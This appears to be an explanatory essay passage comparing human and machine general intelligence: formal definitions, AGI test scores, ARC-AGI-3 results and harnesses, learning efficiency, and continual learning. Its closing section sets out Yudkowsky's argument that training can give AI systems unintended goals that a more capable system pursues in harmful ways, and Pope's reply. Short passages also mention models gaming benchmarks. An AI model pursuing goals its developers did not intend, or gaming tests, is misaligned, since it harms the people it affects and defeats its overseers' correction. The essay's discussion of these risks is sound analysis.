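Here π is the agent, a person or program that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every extra bit. The sum (Σ) of the weighted rewards over all environments in E is Υ (upsilon), the agent's universal intelligence.

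Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs were 3, 4 and 10 bits long. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/16 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the third environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.001. An agent that earned half the reward in all three would score about 0.094, nearly a hundred times as much.

Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, the formula gives simple environments more weight, so an agent that looks for simple patterns can do better than one that doesn't. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of language could give almost any agent a very high or very low score.

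The weights also have little to do with what people care about. An environment whose program is 100 bits longer than another's gets about 10<sup>30</sup> times less weight, so any single skill as complicated as speaking French adds almost nothing to the total. The formula is useful mainly for stating precisely what complete generality would mean.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) keeps the idea but drops the arithmetic. It defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. This definition is closer to the idea of a general-purpose learner, but it is no easier to test.

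### Scoring models on human abilities

A more practical method is to give machines the kinds of test psychologists give people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities at least match those of an educated adult in breadth and strength. The researchers based their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

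The team chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points. They scored two of OpenAI's models.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
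| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total doubled in two years, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The tests include recalling the name of someone the user introduced yesterday and applying a formatting rule agreed earlier in the week. Developers work around the problem by putting long records of earlier work into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because it uses one strength to hide a weakness, and they argue that it will not be enough for tasks that build on weeks of experience. The workaround still has some value, since a person with amnesia can manage many things by keeping a good diary.

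Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. For example, a model could score 90 while remembering nothing from one day to the next. They deliberately left out physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which uses their scores, lists 16 broad abilities from the psychological literature, including smell, touch and control of movement.

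Using a well-educated adult as the standard is a larger problem for comparing machines with people in general. A Netsilik hunter who had never seen writing would lose all 10 points for reading and writing, most of those for mathematics, and up to 8 for knowledge of science, history and similar subjects. Even with full marks on everything else, the hunter could score only a little over 70. A child of the same parents could have learned all of this at school, so a low score does not prove a lack of capacity.

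The scores are also getting old. On the definition's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and laboratories have since released several stronger models.

### The general factor among models

Researchers can also look for a general factor by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on the same five tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in those 19 models' scores, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent typical of people.

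This is partly because later models are better at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77 per cent. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had earlier found 66 per cent in a much larger sample of 591 models. Shared training data may also explain some of the correlation, since many companies train on much the same parts of the internet.

On a set of four tests, the factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group included the first models that work through long chains of reasoning before answering. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised, and that AI is therefore not moving towards general intelligence in the psychological sense. But the first group had only eight models and the second only four,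 and he accepts that these are too few to confirm the change.

Even a reliable decline would not mean that models could do fewer things, because a general factor does not measure the range of tasks that machines or people can do. If every model could do every task equally well, the models would be as general as possible, but there would be no factor to find because their scores would not differ.

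Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index to track progress. GPT-4 scored 126 on it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162. The index is for comparing models with one another, so it does not show how close either model is to a person.

### What the newest models can do

The same organisation's hardest mathematics problems, Tier 4 of FrontierMath, are research-level. When they came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra had solved about 98 per cent of a corrected set, and the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved. The test is now too easy to show which of the leading models is better.

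This result is remarkable, but it shows depth in only one field, as Deep Blue's chess did. Unlike Deep Blue, GPT-6 Astra is a general model that people also use for programming and office work, and OpenAI did not have to build a separate machine for mathematics.

Exam problems are usually short and have definite answers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, instead estimates how long a task they can complete. Its "50 per cent time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR put this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in 2026. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks.

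A model with a 16-hour horizon may still be unable to replace an employee for two days, because most of METR's tasks involve software and have clear rules for success, whereas many jobs depend on unstated wishes or on other people. A 50 per cent success rate is also low for work that others depend on. A model that completed each task half the time would finish a project requiring five such tasks in a row about 3 per cent of the time, assuming that success on one did not affect the next.

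Research is a harder test because it requires deciding what is worth doing and whether the result means anything. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported that they had given AI agents (models that can carry out many steps on a computer) the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A second model had a similar outcome on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and many human researchers would also fail to satisfy these judges. But the engineering was good enough for the research to reach a conclusion, so the agents failed at least partly because of poor judgement.

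### Uneven skill

A person who writes well can also fill in the missing letter of a short word. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for writing clear prose but none on their test of letters and words. Language models usually receive text in chunks, so their input does not directly show the spelling. GPT-5 passed the same test two years later. It also got full marks in mathematics, including calculus, but none for visual reasoning, which includes identifying the flat shape that cannot be folded into a given cube.

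Researchers call this pattern "jagged". It matters because most examinations test only a small sample of what somebody can do. A driving examiner does not need to check that a candidate can recognise a cow in the road, because nearly everyone who can drive can also do that. The examiner cannot assume this of a machine. A machine's high score is therefore weaker evidence than a person's about untested abilities, even if it is accurate for the tested ones.

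Models also invent facts. One test question asks what key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, though he never fought there. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 received any points for avoiding such inventions. People misremember things too, but a reader commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* points out that philosophy professors can usually say which topics they know less well. The reader thought language models' errors were much harder to predict.

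Human skills are uneven as well. The Pirahã hunt expertly but cannot keep exact track of eight objects without number words, and many people who can drive across a city cannot draw a map of it. Another reader compared the gaps in language models to effects of brain damage such as amnesia, which do not stop us from regarding a person as generally intelligent. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because we can often explain a healthy person's gaps by what they have had a chance to practise, while GPT-4 had trouble with letters despite having seen correct spelling in an enormous amount of text.

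If unevenness is normal, ranking minds from less to more general may be a mistake. According to an announcement from CHIA, a Cambridge research centre, an article in *Science* rejects the idea of a single ladder leading to human-level AI and proposes asking whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. This is sensible advice for choosing a tool, but it does not answer the older question of whether people can learn things that machines cannot.

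### The argument that general AI has arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by four researchers, two of them philosophers. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They saw no sharp line between systems that have it and systems that don't, but they said people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

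Their main argument is about fairness. We do not look inside other people's heads before calling them intelligent. We judge them by what they say and do, and become more confident as the evidence accumulates. Johnson, writing for the researchers' university, describes three levels of evidence:

- The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The second includes gold medals in academic olympiads and solving problems at doctoral level in several fields.
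- The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve.

The researchers think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third.

They also reply to several objections. One is that models do not set their own goals. The researchers answer that an oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent, which is reasonable if intelligence means the ability to solve problems. Another objection is that models have no body. The researchers answer that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence, but this reply is weaker, because Hawking had a body and grew up moving around like other children. The researchers also define general intelligence by what people can do, then dismiss some of those things as a human-centred bias, as the philosopher Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous.

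Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long criticised neural networks, is among those who reject the claim. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that its supporters confuse high scores on tests, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) summarises Capraro's further points that doing well on a test is different from coping with something new, and that two systems can give the same answer by completely different processes.

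### Where the disagreement is about facts

Researchers need to check whether test scores predict success with new problems, because companies sometimes train models on questions very like those in a test. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend rewording the questions or using similar new ones, since a model that has memorised the answers will then do worse.

*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a preprint that makes the same case against AGI, acknowledges that language models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. A model cannot have memorised the solution to an open problem unless someone had already published it unnoticed, so memorisation is no longer enough to explain success in mathematics. It may still explain results on older tests that have been on the internet for years.

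The sceptics' stronger argument is that real work differs from tests. The two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied are an example, and similar experiments could settle how common such failures are. If models did the work of many occupations reliably for months with little human help, Marcus's objection about flexibility would lose most of its force, whereas continued failures on ordinary tasks outside the tests would make the *Nature* comment look premature.

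### Where it is about definitions

Other objections would remain even if a model passed every test. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could answer any typed question, but nobody would call it intelligent because its programmers would have done all the thinking. If conversations could be up to 1,000 characters long and used 30 symbols, the table would need about 10<sup>1,477</sup> entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replies that the table's size does not matter, because the example shows that intelligence does not consist of behaviour alone.

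Maudlin is right that behaviour does not logically prove intelligence. But a real language model is far too small to store an answer to every possible question, so it must use patterns that apply to more than one. His example also concerns whether a system is intelligent at all, whereas the claim that machines are narrow is about breadth. A system could be very broad without being intelligent in his sense.

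People also choose different standards of comparison. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes the levels that researchers at Google DeepMind use. A "competent" AGI would do better than half of skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one would do better than 90 per cent. By 2025 the DeepMind researchers thought AI had reached only a lower level, "emerging". Todd notes that employers hire people trained for the job rather than people picked at random. But no single person would do better than half of all skilled doctors, lawyers and programmers, so no human would count as generally intelligent by this standard either.

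*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that models are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess whether the claim holds under different definitions of AGI.

| What the definition requires | Does the claim succeed? |
|---|---|
| High performance on many tasks | Yes |
| A high enough level of both skill and breadth | No |
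| The full range of an educated adult's mental abilities | No |
| Efficient learning of new skills | No |
| Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because "AGI" is not a useful yes-or-no category | No verdict |

One person chose and applied the definitions, and newer models might change some of the answers. For example, they have done much better on the puzzles François Chollet designed to test how efficiently a system learns. But the table shows why two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones adds that companies have money at stake in which definition is used, because the definition determines when they can announce success.

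Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester complains that he then argued from a different list of ten requirements, drawn up for a bet, and that several of these describe something closer to superintelligence. Forrester's own definition requires software that pursues goals across different fields by learning new skills, and it concludes that AGI exists but is not yet very good. Marcus reaches nearly the opposite verdict, although both accept that current systems are unreliable.

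### Whether "narrow" is still the right word

It is no longer true that machines differ from people because each machine can do only one kind of thing. Deep Blue was narrow, and so was a network that could play only Breakout, but the best language models are not. One model can discuss history, write programs, translate and solve research problems in mathematics, which is a wider range of intellectual work than any one person can do well.

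People still have a wider range of abilities in other ways. An ordinary adult can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, calm a frightened child and learn a colleague's habits over several months. Language models need a robot to do the physical parts of such tasks, and they lack a person's continuous memory of working with somebody. Their failures are also harder to foresee than a person's.

The word "learner" is harder to apply to machines than to people. Training a large network has produced skill in many unrelated fields, much as an upbringing does, so the network and its training procedure together look like a general-purpose learner. But developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it. After that, the model can use new information in its input but doesn't gain lasting skills from it, whereas a person uses the same brain to work and to learn.

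## How much experience people and machines need to learn something new

A person and a machine can reach the same level of skill after very different amounts of practice. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself during training, whereas someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill through enough practice or built-in knowledge.

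### Chollet's definition

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For a single task, his formula reduces to roughly this:

efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the useful knowledge a learner starts with, and experience is the useful information it picks up while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test differs from the practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that two learners reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.2 of experience and the other 0.5, dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives efficiencies of 2 and 1. The full formula averages such results over many tasks. A model that knows a great deal may still learn slowly. As Aguilera Briones points out, this definition therefore measures a different quantity from definitions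 based on performance.

Nobody can calculate the terms exactly, because Chollet based them on the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter did. He instead designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to keep priors and experience small and equal across test-takers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rules involve only basic ideas that infants may already have, such as objects and simple geometry.

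The test remained hard for AI for about five years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles, and models made real progress only when they began to reason at length before answering. The foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, suspects that later models also had a lot of practice. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' number code for colours, which the prompt had not given. If models can practise on thousands of similar puzzles, a high score may again reflect how much they have practised more than how efficiently they learn.

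### Inside an ARC-AGI-3 game

The foundation released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of 135 small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can use up to five keys, an undo key and mouse clicks, but gets no explanation of the rules or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

Players of a game called bp35 have to discover its rules by trying things. One key moves the player's piece a cell to the left unless a solid block is in the way. When gravity points upwards, the piece rises whenever the cell above it is clear. Clicking on a green support removes it. Later levels add rules or combine earlier ones. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried to use it and gave up the idea.

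The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes. The scorer divides a human baseline by that number and squares the result, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more. The table shows an invented game with five levels.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Program's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
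| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% |

The program finished four of the five levels, but its weighted scores add up to 4.75 out of 15, or 32 per cent. A low total can therefore mean that a player learned the game slowly rather than not at all.

### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July. On 3 September ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

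The two results come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. In the Standard harness, only the notes a model writes carry over from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model had to work out the game again each time, and it lost the record of its oldest moves once the history grew long. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games.

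Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with an official score of 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges making the same mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article also reports that even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

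The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing models, because every company's model works under the same conditions, but the 99.9 per cent figure is in one respect better for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a later model had reached 100 per cent, although users complained of faults.

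### What the human baseline means

The foundation tested each game on about ten members of the public who had never seen it before, and kept the game if at least two of them finished it. So when it says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it does not mean that everyone can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another, bp35, did. Overall, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

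The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the foundation has published the human records, so others can check the estimate. The hidden games used for the official scores are harder, so even Astra's 62.7 per cent was probably higher than an average person would score.

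In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. This is stronger evidence than any examination score against the idea that machines need more experience than people to learn, because the games were new and Astra had to learn each one as it played.

But counting actions leaves out the money spent and any earlier practice. Astra's run at its highest reasoning setting cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 hidden games, while the foundation paid testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra may also have practised on similar games during training. The foundation made the hidden games differ from the public ones to limit the benefit of such practice. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that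 the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

People and models also seem to learn the games in fairly similar ways. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and compared 144 successful games with published records from language models. Both groups made comparisons with familiar things in about a quarter of successful games and corrected about three-quarters of their mistaken conclusions about the rules. People explored without a particular hypothesis more often than the models did. They also described rules loosely in half their games, compared with 14 per cent for the models, but this may be because the people were talking and the models were writing.

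### Words heard and words read

Counting a player's actions in a game leaves out everything the player learned before it started. For language, researchers can estimate a learner's total exposure. A child hears very roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 12. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, roughly 270,000 times the upper limit of 100 million for the child.

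Some children learn language from much less speech than this. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues found that people spoke directly to young Tsimane children in Bolivia for less than a minute per daylight hour, although the children also overheard other conversations.

The ratio exaggerates how much text a machine needs to learn a language, because Qwen3 also learned programming, science and more than a hundred other languages. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words. The winner of the first round outscored some models trained on trillions of words. The organisers' tests include telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In the second round, in 2024, the best entries changed the training text, the learning goal and the design of the network. But entries that used more computing power also tended to do better, and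 no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' own models.

These results show that a network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. However, a network can go through the same text many times, so the results do not establish that it learns as a child does. The organisers limited entrants to ten passes in 2025. The models are also much worse than a twelve-year-old at holding a conversation.

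Word counts leave out everything else a child sees, hears and does. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second. That makes about 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, or roughly 36 trillion tokens at three bytes each. Much of this must be repetition, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Blind children learn to speak at close to the usual age, so visual data cannot be the main reason children need so few words.

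Some word meanings may be learnable from little data. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera on one child's head. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the matching picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, warns that a definition becomes less exact if its terms mean different things for people and machines. Chen's example is memory, but "experience" has the same problem. We can count a child's words and a model's tokens, but we have no agreed way to include a conversation, a fall or an hour with a toy in the child's total.

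### Learning to play video games

Video games allow a closer comparison, because people and programs can play the same game. In 2017 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues reported that people took minutes to learn to play several Atari games well, while the best programs needed hundreds of hours. DeepMind's Atari program had played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days without a break.

People seem to learn faster than machines partly because they already know so much. Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a simple game that had ladders, spikes, monsters and a key. They made versions in which plain blocks replaced the familiar pictures, objects blended into the background, or things that looked alike behaved differently. People finished the original in about two minutes but took more than 20 without most of the familiar cues. Most of the changes made little difference to a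 learning program, which had no expectations about ladders or monsters.

In Chollet's terms, much of people's apparent efficiency in the original game came from their priors. Dubey's team found that knowing what a ladder is mattered less than general expectations, such as that the world contains objects and that similar things behave alike. ARC-AGI-3 removes ladders and keys but keeps objects, gravity and things that move with a purpose, so human testers still bring a lot of useful knowledge to it.

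Programs have since come to need much less experience. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues described EfficientZero, which learned each of 26 Atari games separately from about two hours of play. It did at least as well as a human games tester on about half of them. The program learns a model of how the game works and uses it to plan, so it can learn more from each move. Also in 2021, Tsividis and colleagues built a program that started with ideas about objects, goals and other agents, and it learned 90 simple games about as quickly as people did.

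Machines therefore no longer always need far more practice than people to learn a game. Whether people or machines learn more efficiently depends on how one counts prior knowledge. EfficientZero started with no experience of anything, while its human rival had decades of experience. Astra also had vast prior experience, but it came from its training text rather than from the new game.

### Learning that lasts

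If Astra discovers in bp35 that clicking a green support removes it, the discovery disappears unless somebody keeps it in the model's input. Researchers call this in-context learning. Training instead changes the network's settings, or weights.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once they are in use. Children decide whether to watch, experiment, imitate or ask, whereas engineers choose what a model trains on and in what order. The three researchers outline a plan for developing a machine with one system for learning by observation, another for learning by action and a third that switches between them, but they don't present a working version.

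Using a trained language model leaves its weights essentially unchanged, but the model can still learn a substantial amount from the text it is given. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that models learned mostly from the translated sentences and little from the explanations of grammar.

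It is difficult to let a model's weights keep changing in use because old and new skills share the same weights. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number, and then to add two. As it learned the second skill, it quickly lost the first. People forget too, but learning the two-times table does not usually make them forget the one-times table.

Continual learning methods aim to let a model keep what it learns during use without losing what it learned before. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts. Its score on an older set of questions fell by 89 per cent when they adjusted all its weights, but by 11 per cent when they adjusted only the parts of a special memory that the model used most for the new facts.

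In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found a way to make what a model learns from its input last. They gave one copy of a model a worked example in its input, then trained another copy to answer the same way without the example. The model learned several skills one after another with little loss of the earlier ones. But the researchers decided what it should learn and when, and they tested only a few skills in a laboratory, far less than an apprentice learns in the first year. The contrast between people and machines is therefore still fairly strong for lasting learning, though it is now weak for learning a new game.

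### Whether evolution counts as training

A child may need fewer words than a model because some of the learning already happened during evolution. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has called the training of language models on text a "crappy evolution". If training corresponds to evolution plus a childhood, it is unfair to compare a model's trillions of words only with what a child hears.

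Evolution passes on far less information than training stores in a model. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A trained model can also name countries and understand sentences, which a newborn cannot do. Most of what a model gains from training therefore resembles what a person learns after birth. Evolution is more like the work of engineers who try many kinds of network and keep those that learn best. Dupoux and colleagues propose automating this work with an outer process, similar to evolution, that adjusts a learner's starting state and an inner process that represents the learner's lifetime.

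The fair comparison depends on the question. If we are asking what a human infant can learn, inherited knowledge is part of the infant's capacity, and only what happens in its lifetime counts as experience. This is the relevant comparison for the Stone Age child in the city. If we are asking whether brains use a better learning procedure than machines, we have to allow for what evolution supplied. Chollet's formula does this by counting priors as well as experience, but nobody knows what value to give a newborn's priors.

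### Yudkowsky and Pope on the road to the Moon

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the early 2000s that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks human evolution shows what training can produce. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were better at making hand axes, hunting and outwitting one another. It did not select for skill in rocketry, yet people with much the same brains reached the Moon. This is Wallace's puzzle, and Yudkowsky's answer is that selection for solving many practical problems happened to produce a general ability to solve problems.

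Yudkowsky argues that an AI system trained on ordinary tasks may be able to do far more than its developers trained it to do. He also expects that abilities could grow very quickly, since a fairly small change in brains seems to separate people from chimpanzees. He expects training to give a machine goals that its developers did not intend, and a more capable machine to pursue them in ways that harm us. He compares this to natural selection, which favored people who left descendants but gave them desires for things like sex and sweet food. People now use contraception to satisfy the desire for sex without having children.

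Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in 2023 that the leap came from culture and not from a sudden gain in the power of individual brains. Most of what other animals learn dies with them, but once humans began to accumulate knowledge, progress became thousands of times faster than genetic evolution. Pope argues that AI will not repeat this leap in the same way, because training stores what a network learns directly in its weights, and language models already learn from human culture.

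Pope also rejects the comparison about goals. Evolution could shape desires only indirectly, through genes that influence how a brain learns, while developers can reward or correct a model's behaviour directly. A modern person who uses contraception also grew up in a very different environment from an Ice Age forager. Pope compares these two people to separately trained models, not to one model that changed its behaviour when it became more capable.

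Pope is right about the timing. People had lived on every continent except Antarctica for thousands of years before anyone built a rocket, and a sudden change in the brain in recent centuries cannot explain that leap. But culture can explain it only if members of the species can learn from culture, and a human upbringing was not enough for Viki the chimpanzee. Human brains had to be capable of learning rocketry before people could learn it from their culture, so Yudkowsky's premise holds even if his inference about sudden gains does not follow.

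His conclusion about goals does not depend on how fast abilities grew. Direct correction is an advantage over natural selection, but it works only on behaviour developers can observe and judge, so it does not guarantee that a model has learned the intended goal. The example of contraception shows that a selection process can produce goals that differ from what it rewarded, but not how often training will do so.

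Continual learning could also weaken Pope's argument. If thousands of copies of a model could learn lasting skills and share them, they might accumulate knowledge much faster than people do, who have to teach each new child from the beginning.
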